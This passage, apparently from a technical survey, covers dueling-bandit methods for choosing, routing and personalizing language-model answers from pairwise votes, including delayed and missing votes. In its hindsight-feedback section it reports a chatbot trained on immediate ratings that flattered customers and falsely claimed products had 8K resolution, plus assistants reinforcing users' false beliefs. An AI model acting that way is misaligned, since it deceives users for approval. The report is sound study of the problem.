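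Earlier methods required the number of duels to be specified in advance, which is awkward for a service with no planned end. RUCB doesn't, and its guarantee covers every round. In tests by Zoghi and colleagues with 16, 32 and 64 search-ranking methods, RUCB had one-fifth to one-tenth the regret of the better of two earlier algorithms. The researchers simulated the clicks from relevance labels rather than collecting them from real users.

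Those tests used α = 0.51, where the proof offers no practical protection. The high-probability bound includes a start-up period during which it allows the worst possible regret. If δ is the permitted chance of failure and m stands for 2α − 1, the length of this period in rounds is

$$\left[\frac{K^2}{\delta}\left(2 + \frac{1}{m}\right)\right]^{1/m}.$$

For three candidates and a 5% chance of failure, this is 540 rounds at α = 1 but about 10¹⁹⁹ at α = 0.51. A developer who wants the guarantee has to accept more exploration than in the version that performed well in the tests.

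### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling uses random estimates instead of optimistic ones. It draws a plausible set of win rates, given the votes so far, and acts as if they were the true ones. A duel needs two candidates, so Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, make two separate sets of draws.

The same 300 votes show how a round works. With a uniform prior, the win rate of candidate 1 against candidate 2 follows the beta distribution Beta(91, 61), whose parameters are the wins plus one and the losses plus one. The other two distributions are Beta(71, 31) for candidate 1 against 3 and Beta(31, 21) for candidate 2 against 3.

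The method first uses the optimistic win rates to discard unlikely winners. Candidates 1 and 2 could each beat two others, while candidate 3 could beat only one, so the method discards candidate 3. Suppose the random draws are then 0.58 for 1 against 2, 0.72 for 1 against 3 and 0.55 for 2 against 3. Candidate 1 beats both others and becomes the first choice.

For the second choice, the method draws new win rates against candidate 1. Suppose candidate 2 gets 0.43 and candidate 3 gets 0.29. Both are below the 0.5 that candidate 1 has against itself, so candidate 1 is also the second choice and the user sees one answer. (At this stage the method also excludes any candidate that has clearly beaten the first choice, since another duel between them would teach little.)

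With these votes, double Thompson sampling picks candidate 1 for both places in about 98% of rounds. The sampled probability that candidate 1 beats candidate 2 falls below one half only 0.7% of the time. RUCB would show candidates 1 and 2 together for the next 160 rounds, with a regret of 0.065 per round. Double Thompson sampling needs far fewer duels than RUCB, but it carries a small risk of serving the wrong candidate for a while.

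Wu and Liu tested the method on two sets of five search-ranking methods, again with simulated comparisons and 500 runs each. In the set with a Condorcet winner, it had lower regret than every other algorithm they tried, including RUCB. In the other set, a version that breaks ties according to expected regret had less than a tenth of the regret of a competing algorithm based on optimism. It also performed well when votes arrived in batches (see the next section).

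Based on the theory, we would have expected a different order. The table gives each method's bound on regret after a million duels, omitting constants and gap sizes.

| Bound | Growth | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | K log T | 138 | 691 |
| RUCB | K² + K log T | 238 | 3,191 |
| Double Thompson sampling | K log T + K² log log T | 401 | 7,255 |

The RUCB figure uses the tighter analysis that Busa-Fekete and colleagues report, because the 2013 proof had a logarithmic term for every pair. For double Thompson sampling, the K² term matters less as T grows, but with ten candidates it remains the larger of the bound's two terms until about 3.5 quadrillion duels. Wu and Liu say their bounds are probably loose. The bounds still show that a long list of candidates leads to high regret, so a developer with 50 versions should discard the obviously weak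 ones offline before users see any of them.

### When the best answer depends on the prompt

Both methods keep one preference matrix for all prompts. A developer who wants to choose a model or a style for each prompt needs a way to carry what one vote shows over to other prompts. The usual approach gives each possible answer a utility, which is a weighted sum of known features:

$$f(x,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,a).$$

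Here x is the prompt, φ(x,a) is a list of d numbers describing candidate a on that prompt, and θ holds the unknown weights. These utilities replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry model, so a candidate's score can vary by prompt. For example, one feature might be 1 if the answer includes a worked example. A vote for such an answer to an algebra question raises the estimated utility of worked examples in general.

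The learner now estimates d weights instead of K² win rates, so the number of candidates matters much less. But regret bounds for this setting typically grow with d√T instead of log T, because two candidates can be nearly tied on some prompts, which may leave no fixed gap to detect. With ten features and a million prompts, d√T is 10,000, or 0.01 units of utility per prompt. With 10,000 prompts, it is 0.1 per prompt.

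These guarantees assume that the features capture everything that matters. When they don't, a neural network can replace the weighted sum, but the uncertainty of its estimates is harder to measure. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) avoids part of this problem with a method that can use any learner that predicts votes nearly as well as the best model in its class. The method's regret bound grows more slowly than T as long as the learner's excess prediction error does too. The bound is useful only if a developer can find a learner with that property, which is hard to prove for a large network.

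### Choosing the second candidate for what it teaches

With features, a developer can calculate how much a vote on a particular pair would reveal. If z is the difference between the features of two answers, the uncertainty about their difference in utility is proportional to

$$w = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{past duels}} z_s z_s^\top.$$

Suppose there are two features, worked examples and length. In 99 past duels, the answers differed by one unit in worked examples only, and in 24 others they differed by one unit in length only. With λ = 1, V has 100 and 25 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is then 0.10 for a pair that differs by one unit in worked examples only, 0.20 for a pair that differs by one unit in length only, and 0.22 for a pair that differs by one unit in both.

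MaxInP, an existing method that Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee start from, discards any answer that is clearly worse than another and shows the most uncertain pair among the rest. It learns quickly, but both answers may be poor early on, when few have been discarded.

CoLSTIM is less aggressive. It adds random noise to each candidate's estimated utility, with more noise for less familiar candidates, and first picks the candidate with the highest total. Its second pick is the candidate with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the first. Each pair therefore includes a plausible favourite and a candidate that might be better.

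Neither method accounts for how many questions remain in which to use what a vote reveals. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, do this with a one-step lookahead. Their rule chooses the pair that minimises the regret on the current question plus the expected regret on the remaining questions after the vote. Suppose the user has ten questions left after this one. One pair has a regret of 0.10 now and leaves an expected regret of 0.20 on each later question, for a total of 2.10. A more informative pair has a regret of 0.25 now but leaves 0.15 on each later question, for a total of 1.75, so the rule chooses it. On the last question, the vote can't improve any later answers, so the rule shows the two answers that seem best.

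In these tests, lookahead reduced average excess regret by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two apparent favourites, a difference within the range of chance. The noise in users' choices and the variety of their questions may already provide enough exploration in short sessions. A developer could reasonably start with the simpler rule.

### Routing prompts among models

A router sends each prompt to the model that seems best for it. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as a contextual dueling bandit. The router represents the prompt and each model as vectors, then picks two models by feel-good Thompson sampling. This version of Thompson sampling adds optimism by favouring draws in which some model does much better than earlier choices.

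The main difficulty was describing the models. In a first simulation, the researchers used a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI to describe them, and regret kept growing at almost the same rate throughout, which meant the router was barely learning. They then fine-tuned smaller embedding models on a few sample prompts and described each language model by the kinds of prompts it handled well. With these descriptions, the regret curve flattened.

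They tested this on two datasets. RouterBench has more than 405,000 stored answers to questions from seven benchmarks, and the researchers simulated votes from the models' benchmark scores. MixInstruct has answers from 11 models, and ChatGPT supplied the preferences. Averaged over five runs, the fine-tuned descriptions led to lower regret than the OpenAI ones on both datasets. They also did better when 120 of the last 420 prompts came from a benchmark the router had never seen.

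None of these votes came from users. The baseline used the same bandit algorithm with different model descriptions, so the tests are better evidence about how to describe models than about whether a bandit beats other kinds of router. The researchers give as a reason for routing that the most successful model in MixInstruct ranked first on only 21% of prompts, but that model might still satisfy nearly everyone if it came a close second on most of the others.

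Learning from duels also raises costs. Developers use routers partly to avoid paying for expensive models, but they have to pay for two answers each time they ask a user to vote.

### Matching a model to one user

Some users want to choose one model and keep it. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a system, CUPID, that tries to find a suitable one within a fixed budget. CUPID estimates how much the user would value each model and how uncertain that estimate is, and keeps a set of guesses about what the user cares about, such as speed or price. It then shows the user the two models whose optimistic value estimates, minus a penalty for cost, are highest. The penalty rises when spending runs ahead of schedule. With a budget of $1 for ten rounds, for instance, a round that costs more than 10 cents makes expensive models less likely to appear in the next one.

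The user can also write a short comment, such as a request for something cheaper, and another language model works out which candidates fit it.

The researchers tested CUPID with 25 OpenAI models and 20 simulated users, five for each of four sets of requirements. The table shows results averaged over the four sets. The second method mostly shows the current favourites but sometimes picks at random, and the third chooses pairs as Chatbot Arena did.

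| Method | Runs that settled on a suitable model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| CUPID | 100% | $0.056 |
| Occasional random choice (ε-greedy) | 85% | $0.060 |
| Arena-style selection | 65% | $0.090 |
| RUCB | 25% | $0.128 |

CUPID's lead over occasional random choice is three users out of 20, which could easily be chance. RUCB's poor result is unsurprising, because 25 models form 300 pairs and RUCB treats every untried pair as one that either model might win. After a short session, it has therefore ruled out almost no models.

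CUPID typically settled on a model after one to three votes. Two votes have only four possible outcomes, too few to identify one of 25 models, so most of the information must have come from elsewhere. CUPID also had access to each model's specifications and the comments, and the simulated users voted by checking those same specifications against their requirements. The test therefore shows that CUPID can combine these sources, but it provides little evidence about learning from votes on the answers themselves.

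The researchers also ran a study with 51 people, who voted without knowing the models or which system had chosen them. They then rated the final choices of CUPID and the Arena-style method. Nguyen and colleagues report that CUPID cost less and that its choices were about as good or better, especially when people had no explicit list of requirements. The study is better evidence about ordinary use than the simulation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the comments.

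### Learning from earlier users

A new user has no voting history and may leave before the system has learned much. Puech and colleagues' method, CODuel, starts by learning common kinds of preferences from earlier users' votes. It treats the new user as a mixture of these and adjusts the mixture after each vote. If this approach hasn't predicted earlier users' choices better than learning about each user separately, CODuel uses the separate approach instead.

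The researchers tested the method on a simulated tutoring service. Each of 350 students asked 24 questions, and for each question the system chose two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof or a set of guiding questions. A language model simulated the students. Choosing the two styles at random causes some avoidable regret, and the researchers measured how much of it each method removed for three groups of students.

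| Method | Eight written profiles | Combinations of traits | Traits plus quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best rival method | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel without earlier users' votes | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| RUCB, all students combined | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| One fixed pair for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |

Votes from earlier students account for much of the gain, and their value grows with time. Compared with learning about each student separately, CODuel had 14% to 16% less excess regret among the first quarter of students and 27% to 31% less among the last quarter. The fallback also matters, because in another simulation where users had nothing in common, CODuel without it did 13% worse than learning about each user separately.

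The methods learned only from simulated votes. Two of the researchers judged 204 pairs of answers, and the language model agreed with one 74% of the time and the other 73%, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. That makes the simulated votes plausible, but two people can't represent the range of tastes among real students. Preference may also be the wrong goal, since the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches them most.

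### Answers from a model in training

In online training from human feedback, the candidates are answers from a chatbot that changes as votes arrive. The developer treats the prompt as the context, shows two answers, and uses the vote to update a reward model or the chatbot itself.

Sampling both answers from the current model provides some exploration, but less as training makes its answers more alike. Suppose the model uses one style 99% of the time and another 1%. Two random answers will differ in style only about 2% of the time, so collecting 200 comparisons between the styles would take around 10,000 votes, compared with 200 if the developer asks for one answer in each style.

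A middle course is to generate, say, eight answers, remove those that the reward model scores clearly lower, and show the remaining two whose difference in score is most uncertain. This takes more computing time but no more of the user's time. It works only if the uncertainty estimates are accurate, because if the reward model wrongly gives an unusual style low scores with high confidence, answers in that style will be removed before anyone can vote on them.

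### Limiting losses against a baseline

A learner can have low total regret and still give poor answers early on. It usually replaces a version that people already find acceptable, and users who see two poor answers in the first week may not return for the better ones. Conservative dueling bandits require the service never to fall too far behind the existing version, called the baseline.

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee define an answer's score, s, as its probability of beating the best available answer, so the best answer scores one half. After every round, the scores of the better answer in each pair must add up to at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's total:

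$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \max\{s_i(\text{first}),\, s_i(\text{second})\} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} s_i(\text{baseline}).$$

Here α is the permitted shortfall, unrelated to the α in RUCB. The MaxInP-BC method keeps a running safety budget. Suppose the baseline's score is 0.40 and α is 0.1, so the service has to average at least 0.36. The method calculates that an informative new pair's average utility is at most 1 unit below the best answer's. The better answer in the pair is then guaranteed to score at least 0.5 − 1/4 = 0.25, so it could fall short of 0.36 by as much as 0.11.

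If the budget is below 0.11, the method shows the baseline alongside another promising answer instead. The better of those two scores at least 0.40, which adds 0.04 to the budget. After three of these rounds the budget is 0.12, which is enough for the method to show the new pair.

During the cautious rounds, the method pairs the baseline with the partner whose difference from it is most uncertain. This keeps at least half of the new pair's uncertainty measure, w, so the method continues to learn. Showing the baseline against itself would also be safe but would provide no information.

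In simulations, MaxInP-BC stayed within the limit in every round but had somewhat higher regret than the version without a limit, which broke it early on in nearly all settings. In theory, the extra regret doesn't grow with the number of users, but it is proportional to 1/α², where α is the permitted shortfall, so halving α quadruples it. The bound on the extra regret is too loose for planning. It is about 3 billion units before constants with ten features, a permitted shortfall of 10%, utility differences of up to 5 and a baseline within 1 unit of the best answer, largely because of the saturation problem discussed earlier.

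To use the rule, the developer needs to know the baseline's score, or at least limits on it, which requires some idea of how much better the best answer could be. The rule also ignores the worse answer in each pair, so a user who gets the usual answer beside a terrible one counts as fully served, even if they read the terrible one first or believe it. For medical or legal questions, a developer would need a separate safety check on both answers.

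### The burden of showing two answers

One objection to all of these methods is that they make users read and judge two answers when most came for one. The standard definition of regret ignores the time this takes, so showing two equally excellent answers counts as zero regret even if the user resents having to choose.

Search engines largely avoided the problem by using the mixed lists described earlier, because people voted simply by clicking. There is no obvious way to blend two essays or two pieces of code like this.

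Few people need to vote when the goal is to find a single winner. In the three-candidate example, ruling out both losers takes about 700 duels among a million users, so fewer than one in a thousand would see two answers. If the time each user spends on a duel counted as 0.02 units of regret, total regret would rise from 49 to 63. The developer can also spread the duels out, as Arena did when it turned only 10% of ordinary chats into duels. Asking fewer people at a time delays the result, and meanwhile everyone else gets the current favourite, which may not be the best candidate.

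Another reply is that a user who sees both answers can use the better one, so pairing a new version with the familiar one still leaves them the answer they would have had. The conservative rule counts only the better answer for this reason. The argument is convincing for two email drafts, which people can compare at a glance, but much less so for two long answers on a subject the user doesn't know.

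The objection is strongest for personalization, because each user's votes are needed to learn that user's tastes. The tutoring test required two different answers to all 24 questions, so even a system with perfect knowledge of every student's tastes would have had to show a second-best answer beside the best one. This alone accounts for 35% to 39% of CODuel's total regret. A real service could stop asking for comparisons once one style was clearly ahead, and ask again only when the student's questions changed.

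## Handling votes that arrive late or never

The methods in the previous section update their estimates after every vote, but many real votes don't arrive on time. A user may still be reading the answers, or may have taken what they needed and closed the page without voting. Some votes come too early, before the user has run the code or followed the advice, and others go out of date as tastes change. Waiting brings in the pending votes but not the ones users never cast, and it leaves the developer relying on older opinions.

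Feedback can take weeks to arrive. *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Yi, Kang and Li, 2024) cites data from the advertising company Criteo, which received 35% of responses to ads within an hour, about half within a day and 13% only after two weeks. A vote's arrival probability is the chance that it has come in by a given time. For these ad responses, it was 0.35 after an hour.

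### When silence counts as a choice

Sometimes the developer can't tell a pending vote from a decision. Yi and colleagues give the example of a shopper looking at one product while the site suggests another in the sidebar. Until the shopper clicks on the suggestion, they appear to prefer the original product. A chatbot that shows B's answer by default and offers A's behind a button has the same problem, because everyone who hasn't yet pressed the button seems to prefer B.

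In their model, a 1 in the data means that the first candidate won, and a 0 means either that it lost or that the vote is still pending. Suppose A is listed first in 100 duels, its true win rate is 0.6 and half of the votes have arrived. A has 30 recorded wins, so its win rate appears to be 30/100 = 0.30. The correction divides by the number of votes that should have arrived by now:

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{recorded wins}}{\text{sum of arrival probabilities}} = \frac{30}{100 \times 0.5} = 0.60.$$

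Older duels add more to this sum. If 50 duels are a day old, each with an arrival probability of 0.8, and the other 50 are an hour old, each with a probability of 0.2, the sum is again 50.

Randomising which candidate is listed first removes part of the bias even without a correction. In another 100 duels with B listed first, B would have 20 recorded wins and A would appear to win the other 80. Over all 200 duels, A's apparent win rate is 110/200 = 0.55, which understates A's advantage but still correctly puts A ahead.

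The correction requires an accurate arrival probability. If the developer assumes half of the votes are in when only 40% are, A has 24 recorded wins and a corrected win rate of 24/50 = 0.48, so A seems to be losing. The risk is greater when votes arrive at different speeds for different candidates. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays (2020)*, which studies numerical payoffs rather than duels, describes this as an identifiability problem. Thirty recorded successes in 100 trials could come from a candidate that succeeds 60% of the time with half of its results in, or from one that succeeds 30% of the time with all of them in.

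### Two algorithms for pending votes

Yi and colleagues propose two algorithms, which require different knowledge about delays. RUCB-Delay adapts RUCB, the optimistic method described earlier, and needs the arrival probability for every waiting time up to a cutoff. It replaces each win rate with the corrected one and adds more optimism when many votes are pending:

$$u = \hat p + \frac{\sqrt{\alpha N \ln t}}{\tilde N},$$

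where N is the number of duels between the two candidates and Ñ is the sum of their arrival probabilities. With 100 duels and half of the votes in, the added optimism is twice what it would be if every vote had arrived. Reducing it to that level would take 400 duels.

MRR-DB-Delay requires only the average delay as input. It runs enough duels between every remaining pair that the pending votes can't change a win rate by much. It then drops any candidate that is clearly losing to another and repeats with a smaller margin. If the average delay is 100 rounds, about 100 votes are pending at any time. Keeping their effect on a win rate below 0.05 takes around 2,000 duels per pair, or 90,000 in total for ten candidates.

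The researchers simulated up to 200,000 rounds, with an average delay of 100 rounds, on each of six preference matrices, including ones from search-ranking methods, tennis results and people's choices of cars and sushi. RUCB-Delay had the lowest regret on every dataset except tennis. Ordinary RUCB, which counted pending votes as losses, didn't converge on any of the six.

A likely reason RUCB fails is that it lists its champion first, so pending votes count against the candidate it currently favours. If A is the champion and 100 of its 1,000 duels with B are pending, its true win rate of 0.60 appears as 0.54. The error is larger with fewer duels, and RUCB may abandon a good champion before its votes arrive.

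RUCB-Delay's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than its performance in these simulations. The main terms of its regret bound are multiplied by 1/τ², where τ is the chance that a vote arrives by the next round. The simulations used τ = 0.01, so the multiplier was 10,000.

The tests support the correction for services where a missing response looks the same as a choice. On a page with two voting buttons, the developer knows which votes are pending and can leave them out. The simulations didn't include that option.

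### Weighting votes by their chance of arriving

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, extend the idea to candidates described by features. They wait up to M rounds for each vote and treat anything later as missing. The developer has to know ρ, the probability that a vote arrives within this window. Their method, which comes in a linear and a neural-network version, fits the weights θ by minimising

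$$-\sum_s \Big[ z_s \ln \sigma(\theta \cdot x_s) + (1 - z_s) \ln \sigma(-\theta \cdot x_s) \Big], \qquad z_s = \begin{cases} 1/\rho & \text{if a win has arrived} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

plus a penalty for large weights. Here x is the difference between the two candidates' features, σ is the logistic function, and a win means a win for the first candidate.

This is a form of inverse-probability weighting, which earlier sections used to correct for pairs that users rarely saw. If ρ is 0.5, each win that arrives adds two wins and removes the loss that the method recorded for a win that didn't arrive. In the example with 100 duels, the 30 recorded wins count as 60, which gives the correct rate of 0.60.

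Inverse-probability weighting usually leaves out missing votes and gives arrived wins and losses the same weight of 1/ρ. When ρ is the same for every duel, this gives the same estimate as using the arrived votes without weights, apart from the effect of the penalty. Wang and colleagues' version still counts missing votes as losses.

Their regret bound is M/ρ times the usual d√T. The M appears because the method weights every arrived win equally, however recent the duel. Votes from the last M rounds haven't had the full window to arrive, so the correction for them is too small, and the proof allows for this error in each of those rounds. Yi and colleagues' estimate avoids the error by using a separate arrival probability for each duel's age.

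The next table applies the bound to the delays Yi and colleagues simulated. The last column uses a less simplified version, with d = 20 features.

| Window, M | Votes that arrive in time | M/ρ | (√d + M)/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1% | 100 | 547 |
| 30 rounds | 26% | 115 | 132 |
| 100 rounds | 63% | 158 | 165 |
| 1,000 rounds | nearly 100% | 1,000 | 1,005 |

Choosing the window by M/ρ would give a window of one round, which would discard 99% of the votes. The other version would give about 30 rounds, which would still discard about three-quarters. Both are poor guides, because their growth with M comes from the imperfect correction of recent votes, and a developer could avoid that growth by using a different estimate.

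### Does weighting beat using only the arrived votes?

If arrival doesn't depend on how people vote, the votes that have arrived are a random sample, and their average is unbiased. Wang and colleagues argue that ignoring missing votes biases the estimates, which is true if "ignoring" means counting them as losses.

The weighted average is also noisier. For a win rate p, the variance per round is

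$$\text{weighted: } \frac{p}{\rho} - p^2, \qquad \text{arrived votes only: } \frac{p(1-p)}{\rho}.$$

With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.84 with weighting and 0.48 without it. After 1,000 duels, the standard errors are 2.9 and 2.2 percentage points, and the weighted average needs 75% more duels for the same precision. Weighting increases the variance by p²(1 − ρ)/ρ, which is positive whenever some votes are missing and the first candidate has any chance of winning.

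The extra noise comes from dividing by the expected number of votes instead of the actual number. Suppose 60 of 100 votes arrive when 50 were expected, and 36 of them are wins. The average of the arrived votes is still 36/60 = 0.60, but the weighted estimate is 36/50 = 0.72.

Even so, Wang and colleagues' method had lower regret than either a method that left out pending votes or a method that filled them in with its own predictions. They tested it on simulated linear, quadratic and cubic preferences, with 20 candidates and 20 features, and on 29 prompt-optimization tasks, each with 500 candidate prompts. Each prompt's score was a language model's accuracy on 50 validation examples, so the prompt tests didn't involve human votes.

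More accurate estimates are therefore unlikely to explain the results. Counting pending votes as losses may instead encourage exploration. The method always lists its current favourite first, so pending votes temporarily lower the favourite's score and may lead the method to try other candidates sooner. This could help if the other methods settled too early on a poor choice.

The penalty for large weights may also explain the difference. If half of the votes are missing, a method that leaves them out has half as many terms in its fit, so the same penalty has about twice as much influence. Tuning the penalty separately for each method would remove this disadvantage. The researchers don't report how they tuned the methods, or the values of M and ρ in the experiments, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right. A direct test would fit every method to the same fixed set of duels. If weighting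 no longer helped, its advantage in the experiments would have to come from which pairs it selected.

Weighting is useful when the chance that a vote arrives depends on something the developer can observe. Suppose again that A wins 70% of votes on programming questions and 40% on letters, and that users ask equally many of each. If 20% of programming users vote but only 10% of letter writers do, A wins 60% of the votes that arrive. Giving each letter vote twice the weight of a programming vote brings A's share back to 55%.

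### What delay costs when it doesn't depend on the vote

Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, showed that a simple method can cope with long delays when feedback arrives independently of how good it is. They studied numerical payoffs, not duels. Their successive elimination method tries each remaining candidate in turn, averages the results that have arrived and drops any candidate that is clearly worse. Ignoring constants, its regret is at most

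$$\frac{R}{q} + d(q)$$

for any share q between 0 and 1, where R is the usual bound without delays and d(q) is the time by which a share q of the results has arrived. If half of the results arrive within a day, the bound is about twice the usual one plus the number of users in a day. It stays the same even if the other half never arrive. A bound that depends on the average delay, like the one for MRR-DB-Delay, can be much worse, because a few responses that arrive months later greatly increase the average.

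Delays hurt optimistic methods more than successive elimination because optimistic methods can keep choosing the same candidate until its results arrive. With K candidates and a fixed delay of d rounds, their extra regret can grow with Kd, compared with d for successive elimination. In a simulation with 20 candidates, elimination began to outperform the optimistic method at a delay of around 200 rounds. Double Thompson sampling may cope well with batches of votes because it makes new random draws every round, so its choices can vary even when no votes have come in.

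### When silence depends on the preference

Suppose 40% of 10,000 users prefer A and 10% of them vote, while 60% prefer B and 5% of them vote. A gets 400 votes and B gets 300, so A appears to win with 57% of the votes. The lead is nearly four standard errors, and collecting more votes in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

Weighting by the overall arrival probability of 7% doesn't help, because 400/(10,000 × 0.07) is also 57%. Weighting each group by its own response rate would work, since 400/0.10 = 4,000 and 300/0.05 = 6,000. But the developer can't calculate those rates without knowing what the silent users preferred.

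To learn what the 9,300 non-voters prefer, the developer could choose 200 of them at random and pay them to vote. If all 200 replied, about 39% would choose A. Combining the two groups would then put A's support at 40%, with a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, which is enough to show that B is ahead. If many of the 200 don't reply, however, the same problem returns on a smaller scale.

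Preferences can also affect how quickly people respond. If users report broken code at once but confirm working code only after a day, all of the first day's reports are failures. A method that permanently drops candidates may discard the best one before its successes arrive. Lancewicki and colleagues simulated this with three candidates, delaying successes for the best one and failures for the other two by 5,000 rounds. Ordinary successive elimination discarded the best candidate.

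Their alternative, OPSE, considers the best and worst cases for the missing results. If 90 of 100 results have arrived and 54 are successes, the success rate among all 100 must lie between 54% and 64%. OPSE adds a margin for sampling error and drops a candidate only when its best case is below another candidate's worst case. Its guarantee depends on how long nearly all of the results take to arrive, which means 97.5% of them for two candidates whose success rates differ by 10 percentage points.

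*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) presents a method that uses only the best case. It counts missing results as successes and divides its trials among the candidates that might be best. Results for the best candidate don't have to arrive at all, because leaving them out can only make it look better. Missing successes for worse candidates don't matter because the method already counts them as successes. Only missing failures make a worse candidate harder to rule out.

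Han also showed that any method can tolerate only so many missing results. Suppose A and B both have 50% reported successes, 40% reported failures and 10% missing results. If all of A's missing results are successes and all of B's are failures, A's true success rate is 60% and B's is 50%. If the reverse is true, B is better by the same amount. The reported data are identical in both cases, so no method can identify the better candidate from them. Over a million users, in one of the two cases, any method must average at least 50,000 fewer successes than always using the better candidate.

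The problem becomes harder well before that limit. If m is the missing share for the worse candidate and Δ is the gap in success rates, the main term in Han's bound is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{(1 - m/\Delta)^2},$$

provided that the other results arrive immediately. With a gap of 10 percentage points, the factor is 4 when 5% of results are missing and 100 when 9% are missing. Han proved that a cost of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. The bound also has a constant above 18,000, so it isn't useful for planning the size of a test.

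These results are about numerical payoffs, but the same ambiguity affects votes. When over 90% of users don't vote, their preferences could reverse almost any outcome of the vote. The developer then needs a follow-up survey or a well-supported assumption about why people vote.

In some cases the delay measures quality. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff (2025)* extends earlier work on medical settings where the delay equals the payoff to choices that depend on context. A software fix could work the same way if its value is the time until the code breaks again. A fix that has lasted 30 days is worth at least 30, so even a pending result gives some information.

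### Votes cast before the results are known

Even when every vote arrives on time, the votes can be misleading if people cast them before they know how an answer worked out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that helped people choose products. They trained one version on judgments made right after the conversation, and the other on judgments made after a language model had simulated the purchase and its result. RLHS, their name for the second method, stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

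The researchers then recruited 200 people for a shopping exercise. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features that the shop didn't display. They decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone rated the chatbot again.

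| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differ by only about a third of a standard error, so they give no useful evidence about which chatbot is better. The later ratings differ by more than five standard errors. If the gap of 0.05 in the first ratings is real, it would become statistically significant with about 3,000 people per group, and the developer would confidently choose the worse chatbot.

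The chatbot trained on immediate judgments had learned to please customers at the time. In one example, a similar model claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Hindsight training removes the reward for such a claim, because the simulated result depends on the product, not on what the chatbot said about it. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation contains errors. But the errors could still favour certain products, which the chatbot would then learn to recommend.

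The study had a clear requirement and a result that people could learn within minutes. Much of the advice people ask chatbots for, such as whether to change careers, has neither. The training used a language model in place of human judges, and the people in the study weren't choosing products for themselves. The experiment is good evidence that early ratings can miss a serious fault, but weaker evidence that simulated outcomes would work for more complicated decisions.

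Later feedback can miss harm too. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that some people regretted sending messages an assistant had drafted about their relationships. But most people who acted on false beliefs the assistant had supported still held them and expressed no regret. If asked later, they would probably have said they were satisfied. The study could detect regret only when people mentioned it to the assistant in the same conversation, so it may have missed people who changed their minds later.

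When the real outcome takes months, a developer may have to rely on a short-term proxy, an early measure that predicts the later one. The usual check is whether the two were correlated for earlier versions. This may not be enough, because a proxy that works for existing versions can fail for a version trained to do well on it. In Liang and colleagues' results, higher initial ratings were correlated with better decisions among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly among those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

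A safer approach is to collect the later judgment from a random sample of users and use it to correct the early votes. Suppose A wins 57% of 10,000 early votes, and the developer asks 500 of those voters again a month later. If 9% have switched from A to B and 1% from B to A, the corrected estimate is 57 − 8 = 49%. Its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 later votes alone. The early votes reduce the uncertainty because most people didn't change their minds. The gain would be smaller if more people switched, and the developer would still have to wait a month to make the correction.

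### When tastes change

The methods so far assume the preference matrix stays the same. Suppose A beats B in 60% of duels for the first 500,000 users, and B beats A in 60% for the next 500,000. Over the whole run they are tied, so always serving A has no regret compared with any fixed choice. But B was the better choice for the second 500,000 users, and serving them A causes a total loss of 500,000 × 0.10 = 50,000.

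*ANACONDA (2022)* uses a similar example to argue for dynamic regret, which compares each choice with the best candidate at that moment. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proved bounds on dynamic regret for sudden changes and gradual drift:

$$\sqrt{SKT} \quad\text{and}\quad V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. S is the number of significant switches in preferences, and V measures the total amount of drift. With ten candidates and a million duels, four switches give a bound of about 6,300, while one unit of drift gives about 21,500. Both are far above the logarithmic regret that is possible when tastes stay the same, because the method has to keep checking candidates that it would otherwise have ruled out.

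A simple way to follow a gradual change is to use only the most recent votes. A short window gives a noisy estimate, while a long one includes outdated votes. If A's win rate changes steadily by v per vote, an average over the last w votes lags the current rate by about vw/2 and has a standard error of about 0.5/√w. When the win rate falls by one percentage point every 1,000 votes, the best window is about 1,700 votes, which gives a lag of about 0.9 percentage points and a standard error of about 1.2.

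This trade-off also helps explain the T^(2/3) in the bound for gradual drift. With the best window, the error in each round is proportional to the cube root of v. If V units of drift are spread over T rounds, v is V/T, so the total error is proportional to T × (V/T)^(1/3) = V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

A change in the mix of prompts can also move A's overall win rate. The developer could distinguish this from a real change in preferences by tracking win rates for each type of prompt. If only the mix has changed, the developer could reweight the existing votes instead of collecting new ones.

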